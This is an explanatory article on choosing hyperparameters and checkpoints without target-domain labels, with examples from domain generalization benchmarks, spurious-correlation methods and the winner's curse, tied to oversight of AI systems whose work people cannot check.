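# Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints for alignment methods without access to the target domain

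## What does it mean to choose a model without seeing the target domain?

In machine learning, model selection means deciding which of several trained models to keep. Developers usually train many versions, score each one on labelled examples that resemble the conditions of use, and keep the version with the best score. They can't do this when no such examples exist, as when they ship a medical classifier to a hospital whose records they have never seen. The same problem arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, once a system's work becomes too hard for people to check. Researchers who study these situations usually do have the missing labels, because they need them to report a score. If they also use those labels to pick the model, the score no longer measures how well the method works for developers who lack them.

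### Twenty candidates and one decision

Suppose a company's coding model writes programs a million lines long. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) uses programs of this size as an example of work that humans cannot reliably supervise, because reviewers cannot tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. So a team trains a second model, a grader, which reads a program and outputs the probability that it does what the user asked. Reviewers can check this for short programs, and the team has correct labels, or *ground truth*, for several thousand of them but for none of the long ones.

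Short programs are the *source domain*, the conditions from which labelled data is available for training and tuning. Long programs are the *target domain*, the conditions in which the grader must eventually work. The two are separated by a *distribution shift*, meaning that the examples the grader sees in use have different statistics from its training examples. For example, a long program can fail because two distant modules make incompatible assumptions, which can hardly happen in a forty-line script.

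Training adjusts the grader's weights, its internal numbers, in small steps that bring its outputs closer to the labels. The team must set the *hyperparameters* by hand. These include the learning rate (how large each step is), the weight on an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), and, for some methods, the layer of the network to read. The team tries two learning rates with two loss weights, which makes four training runs, and saves five copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during each run. This produces 20 models, of which the team can deploy only one. Each model comes from one *configuration*, a full set of choices that includes the hyperparameters, the checkpoint, and the random seed that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights.

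In ordinary machine learning, developers divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and use the test set only to estimate the accuracy of the model they chose. In *early stopping*, they also score the checkpoints of a run on validation data and keep the best one instead of the last, since a model that trains for too long starts to fit the quirks of its training examples.

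All of this assumes that future inputs will resemble the validation set. If the team splits its short programs into training, validation and test sets and follows the procedure correctly, it will choose the best available grader of short programs, which may not be the best grader of longer ones.

Say that configuration 7 gets 94% of held-out short programs right and configuration 12 gets 92%. On long programs, if anyone could measure it, configuration 7 would get 71% and configuration 12 would get 80%, the best of the twenty. The team's *selection rule*, the stated procedure that picks one configuration out of those tried, is "highest accuracy on held-out short programs", and it picks number 7. With true labels for the long programs the team would have picked number 12. That is *oracle selection*, a term Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, use in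 their benchmark of image classifiers under distribution shift. The cost of not having the labels is the *oracle gap*. Writing T(c) for the target score of configuration c:

oracle gap = T(oracle's choice) − T(rule's choice) = 80 − 71 = 9 percentage points.

The gap depends on both the candidates and the rule. If all 20 graders did equally well on long programs, even a bad rule would have a gap of zero.

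### Training, selecting and measuring

Suppose the team now has true labels for 500 long programs, which specialists spent a year auditing. It could add the programs to the training set, which would change the grader's weights. It could score all 20 configurations on them and keep the one that scores best. Or it could first choose a configuration by a rule that doesn't use the 500 programs, then score that one model on them once to measure how good it is.

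Research on methods that work without labels still needs labels to measure how well those methods perform. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) test ways of drawing accurate answers from language models without human labels on the task itself. They score the methods against the ground truth of a held-out test set, and they point out that nobody would have this information for real tasks beyond human ability. Using the labels this way is legitimate because they serve only to evaluate the methods.

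Selection is much easier to overlook. Scoring 20 finished models doesn't change their weights, so a paper can truthfully state that its method trains without target labels even if the researchers used those labels to choose its learning rate and stopping point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute part of the confusion to treating hyperparameter choice as a detail of experimental design. They consider it a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. They also note that some papers omit how hyperparameters were tuned, so readers can't rule out tuning on the test data.

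Sometimes a benchmark's design encourages researchers to select models on the test set. VQA-CP is a collection of questions about images, arranged so that the common answer to a given type of question differs between training and testing. It has official training and test sets but no validation set. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), almost all published methods for VQA-CP used the test set to select models, and some researchers who recognized the problem cited the missing validation set as their justification. This justification has some merit, because a validation set split from the training data would not reflect the changed conditions. But tuning on the test set defeats the purpose of VQA-CP, which is to simulate a situation in which nobody knows the test distribution.

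Language-model research has a similar problem. "Few-shot" learning promises to learn a new task from a handful of examples, but Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, observed that earlier work had chosen prompts, hyperparameters and stopping points using many more labelled examples that were held out from training. They objected that these examples also count as data the method uses. A method that trains on 32 examples and selects with 1,000 has used 1,032, so it should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on all 1,032. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) raises the same issue for methods that train on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, asking why any target labels available for selection shouldn't be used for training instead.

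Fifty target labels are often enough to choose among 20 models, though far too few to train one. A team that will have fifty labels when it deploys should say so and use them, but this doesn't help a team that will have none. Papers have still kept using target labels to choose models. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), which proposes a way to adapt image classifiers to a new domain without the original training data, picks its own model without labels in one comparison and notes that every rival method there reported its best accuracy according to the target labels.

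When the same labels pick the model and produce the reported score, the score goes wrong in two ways. The first is luck. Suppose all 20 graders have a true accuracy of 75% on long programs, and the team tests them on 200 such programs. Their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. If the graders' errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 81%. This error shrinks towards zero as the test set grows.

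The other distortion remains no matter how much data there is. Configuration 12 is better than configuration 7 on long programs, so even with a million labelled examples the oracle would still pick it, and the reported 80% would be quite accurate. But a team without labels would have deployed configuration 7 and got 71%. Reporting 80% therefore overstates what the method delivers to such a team, even though the figure is correct for configuration 12.

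### Selecting by revision

A researcher can select a model using the target domain without running a hyperparameter search. Suppose she tests her method on the target domain and gets 71%. She adds a term to the loss and gets 74%, then rewrites the prompt and gets 73%. She goes back to the old prompt, reads a different layer, gets 77% and writes the paper. She tried only one configuration of each version, but she still used target labels to choose among four candidates.

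*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes machine-learning competitions in which teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data, adjust the model and submit again. A holdout score is a sound estimate only if the model is independent of the holdout data, and it no longer is once a team changes the model in response to a score. Hardt and his co-workers propose releasing scores only through a differentially private algorithm, one whose output barely depends on any single example. The number of times the holdout set can safely be used then grows roughly with the square of its size. This guards against scores that are high by luck, but it cannot remove the advantage of having seen the target, because the scores still come from labels that the deploying team will not have.

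The design of the selection rule can also depend on the target domain. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) distinguishes choosing a configuration from developing the rule used to choose it. A rule may use only source data when applied, even though a researcher picked it from several because it gave the best target scores on the same benchmark. To guard against this, Zaveri develops a rule on two image datasets with their target outcomes visible, freezes it, and then tests it on two datasets that were not used to design it. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution in their experiments on weak supervision. They scored methods against ground truth "many times while iterating", but held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks from this process.

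Readers can rarely check any of this for commercial models. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture on how language models are trained and tested, Lambert says that developers use benchmark scores to choose hyperparameters and "which checkpoint ships". No company discloses which public benchmarks it tuned on and which it held back.

### What the team may know when it chooses

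Without oracle selection, the team may still have several kinds of information about its 20 graders to guide its choice. A supervisor of a superhuman model, one more capable than any person at the task, could have most of the same kinds of information.

| Available when choosing | What the team can do with it | Could the overseer of a superhuman model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | Score the candidates on held-out short programs | Yes, wherever people can check easier work |
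| Several labelled source domains | Train on some kinds of short program, score on a kind left out | Yes, if the checkable work comes in several kinds |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Compare the candidates' confidence and agreement on long programs | Usually, once there is work to judge |
| Weak target labels | Score against hurried reviewers or a smaller model | Yes, with errors of unknown size and pattern |
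| True target labels | Oracle selection | Not in general |

Fields differ in how much of the target domain they allow a method to use. Domain generalization, the subject of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, allows labelled source domains and nothing from the target. Unsupervised domain adaptation also allows unlabelled target inputs, which can be used to compare candidate models. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026), which trains classifiers on quantum measurements, has to choose both hyperparameters and a stopping point without target labels. One of its criteria computes a score from the probabilities that each candidate assigns to the unlabelled examples. Another averages the predictions of all the candidates and picks the one that agrees best with the average.

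*Weak labels* come from a supervisor less capable than the model in training. For the grader, they might be the verdicts of reviewers who spent an afternoon on each long program. Experts can sometimes give a narrower signal with more confidence. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) builds on "complementary labels", in which an expert who cannot name the right answer names one that is certainly wrong. For example, a database engineer may be able to rule out one proposed cause of a crash without being able to confirm that a million lines of code are correct.

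Weak labels are appealing for selection because they come from the target domain, but a grader that reproduces every mistake the reviewers make would match their labels perfectly and get the highest score.

Canavan and colleagues give their simulated overseer a pretrained language model, labelled examples of a much easier task, and unlabelled examples of the hard one. They withhold even the proportion of hard examples whose correct label is "true". This is a realistic starting point, though an overseer may also have some *trusted labels* for the target domain, meaning labels reliable enough to judge a model by. These need not come from a person, since a proof checker can verify some answers and later events can settle others. But they cover only the part of the target domain where checking is possible, and that part may differ from the rest, as short programs differ from long ones.

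### Which alignment methods face this choice

If the team trains the grader on the reviewers' hurried verdicts on long programs, it is using weak supervision. The team hopes that a capable model will learn what the reviewers were trying to judge without learning their errors. The length of training matters a good deal, because a model that fits faulty labels closely enough will repeat the faults. Burns and colleagues study this using small language models in place of the human supervisors.

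In preference training, people say which of two responses they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to predict those judgments. They then train a language model to earn a high predicted score. That score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In Lambert's *RLHF Book*, the training signal is r = r_θ − λ·D_KL, where r_θ is the reward model's score, D_KL measures how far the model's distribution over outputs has moved from the original, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers have to choose λ and decide when to stop training. They can always use the proxy reward to make these choices, but they can't always measure the quality it stands for.

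In safety fine-tuning, developers train a model further on harmful requests that it should decline, usually mixed with harmless ones that it should answer. They choose the mixture, the learning rate and the checkpoint. The target domain includes harmless requests that sound dangerous and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal values that the network computes as it processes a text. Training a probe doesn't change the model. Researchers build probes to detect whether a statement is true or whether a model is being deceptive. They may train one on simple statements with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then apply it to claims that no one can verify. They must choose which layer's activations to use. Some probes train without any labels, by looking for a direction in the activations along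 which a statement and its negation differ. For these, researchers must also choose which end of the direction means "true".

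## What happened to image-classification gains when tuning could not use the test conditions?

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalization, but their papers differed in networks, datasets and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a software testbed called DomainBed to compare the methods under the same conditions.

### Nine algorithms under three selection rules

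The July 2020 version of the study compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. The baseline was *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), ordinary training that minimizes the average error on the pooled source data and ignores which domain an example came from. The other eight use the domain labels. For example, CORAL trains the network to produce internal features with the same mean and covariance in every source domain, and MMD matches the feature distributions using a more general measure of distance. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is the best choice in every source domain.

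Each dataset has between three and six domains. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, while Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by cameras at different locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every domain had served as the target. For each algorithm and target, they drew 20 random hyperparameter configurations. They used 80% of each domain for training or final scoring and kept the other 20% for selection. They ran the whole study three times with fresh hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so that their error bars would include luck in the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

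They applied three selection rules to the 20 configurations. One of them, training-domain validation, pools the held-out examples from all source domains and picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes the target domain resembles the source domains.

Leave-one-domain-out validation is meant to imitate the shift to an unseen target domain. If sketches are the target and photographs, paintings and cartoons are the sources, the researchers train three models for each configuration, leaving out a different source domain each time, and score each model on the domain it didn't train on. They average the three scores, pick the best configuration and retrain it on all three sources. This assumes that domains are like draws from one larger population, so that success on unseen cartoons is evidence about sketches, but the DomainBed datasets provide only two to five source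 domains each.

The last rule, oracle selection, used target labels to choose among configurations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed it 20 queries per algorithm, one for the final checkpoint of each configuration, so it could not use those labels for early stopping. They warn that oracle results can be too high, because the rule uses target labels, or too low, because the query limit excludes some candidates. They don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods.

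The table gives percentage accuracy on the target domains in the July 2020 version.

| Selection rule | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best rival, average | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On average, no rival beat ERM by as much as one point under any selection rule, including the oracle. So the loss of target labels cannot be the main reason the methods scored so similarly. A better explanation is that ERM was stronger than in earlier work. With training-domain validation, it reached 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, where the best earlier results were 84.5% and 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes)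 and careful tuning. In the version they published in 2021, moving from an 18-layer to a 50-layer network added 3.7 points, several times the margin between ERM and most of its rivals.

Equal tuning also brings competing methods closer to ERM. Many of them add a weighted term to ERM's loss, so if the search sets that weight close to zero, the method becomes nearly identical to ERM. A wide enough search will therefore often find a configuration that does about as well as ERM.

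Selecting with target labels (the oracle) raised ERM's average score by 1.9 points. Nearly all of the gain came from two datasets, Colored MNIST (6.5 points) and Terra Incognita (5.5 points). Changes on the other five ranged from −0.4 to +1.4 points, and the only loss was on Office-Home. An oracle limited to final checkpoints can therefore do slightly worse than a rule without target labels.

### Colored MNIST step by step

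The selection rule had its largest effect on Colored MNIST, a dataset IRM's inventors made to test it. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five. The inventors flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can get about 75% right. They also gave each image one of two colours, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

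When the third domain is the target, a model that classifies by colour gets about 85% right in the two source domains, while one that classifies by shape gets 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour model, which gets only 10% on the target, far worse than guessing. With this selection method, ERM scored 10.0% on the target and IRM 10.1%. With the oracle, ERM rose to 30.0% and IRM to 65.2%.

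When either of the other domains is the target, colour relates to the label differently in the two sources. With the first domain hidden, for instance, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 10% in the other, which makes it almost useless in the pooled data. Shape then predicts the label better, and both methods scored 72% or 73% under both selection rules. So IRM's 11.7-point lead under the oracle comes entirely from the third domain.

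IRM's lead over ERM is real in the sense that its 20 configurations included models that mostly ignored colour, while ERM's did not. But a team without target labels would have had no reason to pick one of those models, because they look worse on every source domain. Under training-domain validation, IRM scored 0.2 points lower than ERM.

Leave-one-domain-out validation does no better here. With the third domain hidden, it scores each model on a source domain where colour still predicts the label, so it still selects models that rely on colour. With the first domain hidden, it trains on the second domain and tests on the third, then the reverse. A model that has learned colour gets 10% or 20% on these tests, while a model that has learned nothing gets 50%. The rule therefore probably favours configurations that barely learn, which would explain why ERM fell to 46.0% on the first domain, from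 72.7% with training-domain validation. ERM's average across all datasets is 3.2 points lower under leave-one-domain-out than under training-domain validation, and Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of those points. The overall result is therefore weak evidence against using leave-one-domain-out on natural images.

A single dataset can also change how methods rank by average accuracy. IRM ranked eighth of nine methods under training-domain validation but second under oracle selection. Without Colored MNIST, its oracle average would be 1.8 points below ERM's.

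Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that the developers of an algorithm specify how to select its model, since an algorithm without a selection method is incomplete. They also recommended that researchers who use an oracle say so and state how they limit access to the target domain. They add that oracle results can still help in developing an incomplete method, as long as nobody compares them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

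### What the published version changed

For the version published at ICLR 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz added five algorithms and trained 58,000 models. ERM's averages barely changed, at 66.6 with training-domain validation, 63.2 with leave-one-domain-out and 68.7 with the oracle. Among the other algorithms, CORAL now had the highest average under every selection rule, at 67.5, 65.0 and 69.2 respectively.

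Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state in their abstract that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point. This is true under training-domain validation and oracle selection, but CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level, though they repeated the study only three times, which weakens that claim. They advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

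The Colored MNIST result held up. IRM scored 67.7% there with the oracle against ERM's 57.8%, and 52.0% against 51.5% with training-domain validation. However, IRM lost its high overall rank. Its oracle average fell to 66.9%, level with MMD at the bottom of the table, largely because its accuracy on the DomainNet dataset dropped from 36.0% to 28.0%. MMD had been the best rival under two of the rules a year earlier, but its DomainNet score fell from about 39% to 23%, with a standard error of more than nine points. Rankings by average accuracy could therefore change a lot even when the same researchers ran the same testbed.

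Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that their negative result holds for their setting, and that other methods might improve on ERM with stronger implementations. Later summaries sometimes make stronger claims. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes DomainBed as showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. That is a reasonable inference from how close the scores became, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not rerun the earlier papers' experiments with their original settings to see where each gain came from.

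### Re-evaluations from 2024 to 2026

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives on motion-sensor data rather than photographs, using source validation to choose models. In one of its two settings, no objective significantly beat ERM and several did significantly worse. ERM++, a refined version of ERM, came closest in that setting. Its average gain of 0.8 points was within the noise, though it gained 2.0 and 2.3 points on two of the network types. In the other setting, no objective differed significantly from ERM overall. These results are consistent with DomainBed's, though a method may still help a particular network.

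Attempts to improve the selection rule itself have had limited success. Zaveri found that plausible selection criteria based on the source domains did not reliably improve target scores, even when the search optimized them as intended.

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) defends oracle selection, which chooses models on the target domain. It argues that training-domain validation is unfair to methods built for concept shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. On Colored MNIST, its example, only one method significantly beats ERM without an oracle, and that method adapts itself to the test inputs. The criticism is correct, as the arithmetic above shows, and it explains why a good method may look bad, but it doesn't help a team without target labels find the good configuration. The paper also argues that labelling a few target examples is feasible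 in practice, which helps only teams that can get such labels.

Papers still differ in whether they use target data for selection. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows DomainBed's training-domain validation on five of its datasets. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for activity recognition, mainly uses the same rule but also reports oracle results, which it describes as unsuitable for benchmarking. *PEER pressure* (2025), which trains on a single source domain, follows earlier papers in tuning its hyperparameters on the target test data. It then repeats the comparison with models selected on source images and with models selected on artificially altered source images, and its method still beats the baselines in both cases. A gain found with an oracle can therefore persist when models are selected using only source data, and checking this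 takes little extra work once the models exist.

Information about the target can also leak in through pretraining, and no selection rule can prevent that. Most of these experiments start from a network already trained on a large image collection. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) recommends using weights from self-supervised pretraining, which needs no human labels, and testing each trained model on several target domains instead of one. Yu also warns that information about the test data can enter through the hyperparameter search space, even under DomainBed's protocol. For instance, researchers who know which learning rates have worked on PACS can centre their search on them.

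The problem is worse for models trained on web data. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, does so well on the standard benchmarks without further training that *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) considers the benchmarks too easy for large models. CLIP may do well because its pretraining data included similar images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this explanation by filtering a web dataset into natural photographs and artistic renditions, then training CLIP models on only one kind. Performance on the other kind dropped to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller set of labelled photographs. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize across these domains came from having seen them. Withholding target labels during tuning is necessary, but the model may still have seen the target domain during pretraining.

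### Group labels that serve only for tuning

A related line of research examines failures within a single dataset. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the label in most training examples but is unrelated to what the label means. Waterbirds, a standard test, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Bird type and background together define four groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The minority groups are the target conditions, and a label for an image's group has much the same role as a target label.

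Group DRO, a method for this problem, reduces the error of the worst group during training, but it needs a group label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a cheaper method, JTT. It first trains an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of steps, T, and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong into an error set E. A model that relies on backgrounds will get many waterbirds on land wrong, so E contains far more of them than the training data as a whole. JTT then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples:

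loss = λ_up × (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples).

Neither stage of JTT uses group labels. On two image and two text datasets, its worst-group accuracy averaged 16.2 points higher than ERM's, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The gains ranged from 4.7 points on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, to 33.9 on CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair and the spurious feature is gender.

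But JTT requires choosing T, λ_up, the learning rate, the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights) and the stopping point. Liu and colleagues chose all of these by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They state this in their abstract, and they tuned the ERM baseline the same way, so the comparison between the methods was fair. They then tested tuning by average validation accuracy instead. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent for JTT and two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest current loss, and Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model to find the hard examples.

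| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without group labels, JTT lost 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. It did worse than ERM tuned with those labels (72.6% and 47.2%), a baseline it had clearly beaten before. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically leads to weaker regularization and longer training, both of which hurt these methods. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) attribute part of the sensitivity to the first model fitting its training data perfectly, which leaves no errors to upweight. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs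 (passes through the data) and poorly outside that range.

Tuning needs few labels. JTT kept its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (86.9%) with a validation set of only 119 images, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. The method is therefore practical for a team that knows which spurious feature to worry about and can label a hundred or so examples for it, but it doesn't help a team that hasn't yet discovered the feature, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

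### The comparison on CelebA

Later papers have used these results to argue for methods that need no group labels at all. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, which divides images into regions, clusters the regions into recurring "concepts" such as trees or water, and samples the training data so that rare concepts appear more often. In its comparison of methods on CelebA without group labels for validation, ERM gets 47.7% on the worst group, above JTT (40.6%), CVaR DRO (36.1%) and Learning from Failure (24.4%).

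Arefin and colleagues took these three low figures from an earlier paper's table, so they are not new evidence. The figures are identical to those Liu and colleagues published for tuning by average accuracy. The average accuracies beside them, however, match models that Liu and colleagues tuned for the worst group. JTT's row therefore combines a worst-group score of 40.6% from one model with an average of 88.0% from another, which makes the trade-off look worse than it was for either model.

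Some methods in the comparison still have higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. DivDis reaches 55.0%, and MaskTune, which hides the parts of an image that a first model relied on, reaches 78.0%. CoBalT reaches 81.1% when the stopping rule uses average validation accuracy, and 89.2% when it uses groups inferred from CoBalT's own concepts. With the simpler rule, CoBalT leads ERM by 33 points, almost exactly the gain JTT had with group labels. So JTT's collapse doesn't mean that every gain in worst-group accuracy depends on those labels.

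### A validation set that already contains the answer

On Waterbirds, tuning without group labels still uses group information indirectly, through the makeup of the validation set. The training images mostly pair birds with matching backgrounds, but the validation set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water, which required knowing the background of every image. A plain average over the validation set gives half its weight to birds on mismatched backgrounds, so it penalizes a model that relies on backgrounds even if the tuner never looks at a group label.

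CoBalT's results fit this explanation. On Waterbirds, stopping by average validation accuracy gives the same worst-group accuracy as stopping with human group labels, 90.6%. On CelebA, which has no such deliberate balance, worst-group accuracy is 81.1% when stopping by average accuracy and 88.0% when stopping with group labels. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence of how CoBalT would do with a validation set drawn from the training data.

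JTT did badly on the same balanced set when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, probably because of how they computed the average. Their ERM model got 99.3% and 96.3% in the two groups with matching backgrounds, and 73.3% and 72.6% in the others. A plain average over evenly split test data would be about 86%, but they report 97.3%, which matches an average that weights each group by its share of the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use the same weighting and trace it to earlier work. If Liu and colleagues also weighted validation accuracy this way, birds on the wrong background counted for only 5% of the score used to choose the model. Two papers that report tuning "for average accuracy" on the same images can therefore have used very different amounts of information about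 the target.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of ERM baseline. Arefin and colleagues list ERM without group labels at 62.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, while Kirichenko and colleagues list it at 74.9%. JTT tuned for average accuracy shows no gain over the first figure and is 12 points below the second.

Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this literature tune on group-labelled data, including those that train without it. They argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. Their method trains an ordinary ERM network, then refits only its last layer on a group-balanced part of the validation set, which leaves one hyperparameter to tune. It reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT, which used the same validation labels only to choose its settings.

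## How can the way models are chosen change which method wins?

In the first version of DomainBed, IRM averaged 66.0% and ERM 67.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose configurations on source data. When they used the oracle, which selects with target labels, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%. That reversal depended on Colored MNIST and disappeared in the 2021 version, but similar reversals are easy to produce. They can come from noise, because a high score is partly luck, or from the target labels themselves, which make it possible to pick candidates that are really better. A fresh test set corrects for the luck but not for the advantage of selecting with target labels.

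### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 20 configurations all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher scores each on 1,000 target examples. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, because 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner will therefore appear about 72.7% accurate on average, 2.7 points too high. If the researcher scores it again on new examples, its expected score is 70%.

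When researchers tune a model and then report the winner's own score, that score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias of this kind in tests on 11 open-weight language models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that public leaderboards have the same problem. The top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025.

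Real configurations differ in quality, which reduces the overstatement. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula. Let V be the variance of the errors in the scores, λ the share of the scores' total variance that comes from true differences in quality, and m_k the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. Then

average overstatement = √(V(1 − λ)) × m_k.

When all configurations are equally good, λ is zero and the formula gives the 2.7 points above. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 4 points, λ would be 0.88 and the overstatement only 0.9 points, because the winner would usually be chosen for its true accuracy rather than for noise. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly concludes that the bias is mainly a small-sample problem and stops growing once one candidate is clearly ahead.

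The errors are also rarely independent, because researchers normally score all candidates on the same examples, and an unusually hard batch lowers every score without changing the order. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model search, found that choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.27 points, while a bound that assumes independent errors allows up to 1.30 points. Part of the difference arises because the bound covers the gain over the average candidate, while the 0.27 points is the gain over a candidate already chosen on validation data.

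Selecting on a small set of examples can still inflate scores substantially. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version whenever it beat the current one. When the models reused the same 16 examples in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out examples by 13 to 20 points. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

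*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) isolated the effect of noise by drawing validation and test examples from the same pool, so that neither set held information the other lacked. The study trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. From each search of 30 configurations, it picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but only mildly compared with the effect of splitting the data differently. Rankings barely changed when every method was tuned on the test set. As expected, comparing a test-tuned method with a validation-tuned one was unfair.

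### When noise picks a worse model

Noise can also lead a search to a worse model. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this on small datasets in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They tuned two versions of a classifier that labels new examples by their similarity to training examples. The simple version has one setting for how fast similarity falls with distance, while the flexible version has a separate setting for each input feature. The two versions are the same when all the flexible version's settings are equal, so with perfect tuning the flexible version would be at least as good.

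In practice, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of 13 benchmarks, and the flexible version on only one. On the "heart" benchmark, the simple version got 16.7% of test examples wrong and the flexible version 22.8%, even though the flexible version had the better score on the cross-validation used for tuning. Its extra settings had let the search fit chance patterns in a small sample. Cawley and Talbot conclude that a selection criterion needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be right on average.

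Cawley and Talbot also showed that a flawed tuning procedure can make one method look better than equally good ones. Three classifiers performed about equally when each was tuned afresh on every random split of the data. Cawley and Talbot then evaluated one of the three using a popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five splits and applies the median settings to every split. That classifier appeared significantly better than the other two. The comparison was still unfair when every classifier used the shortcut, because on five of the 13 benchmarks it favoured one classifier significantly more than another.

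This result is less reassuring than that of Fregonara and colleagues, who found stable rankings when everyone tuned on the test set. Their datasets were mostly larger, which probably explains much of the difference. Cawley and Talbot recommended comparing combinations of a learning algorithm and a selection procedure ten years before Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz called an algorithm without a selection method incomplete.

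### What target labels add

Suppose a researcher tries k configurations of a method. Their true target scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the correlation between validation scores and target scores is r. If the two kinds of score are jointly normal, a configuration whose validation score is z standard deviations above average has an expected target score of μ + rσz. The highest of k validation scores is on average m_k standard deviations above the mean. So

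expected target score of the chosen model = μ + r × σ × m_k.

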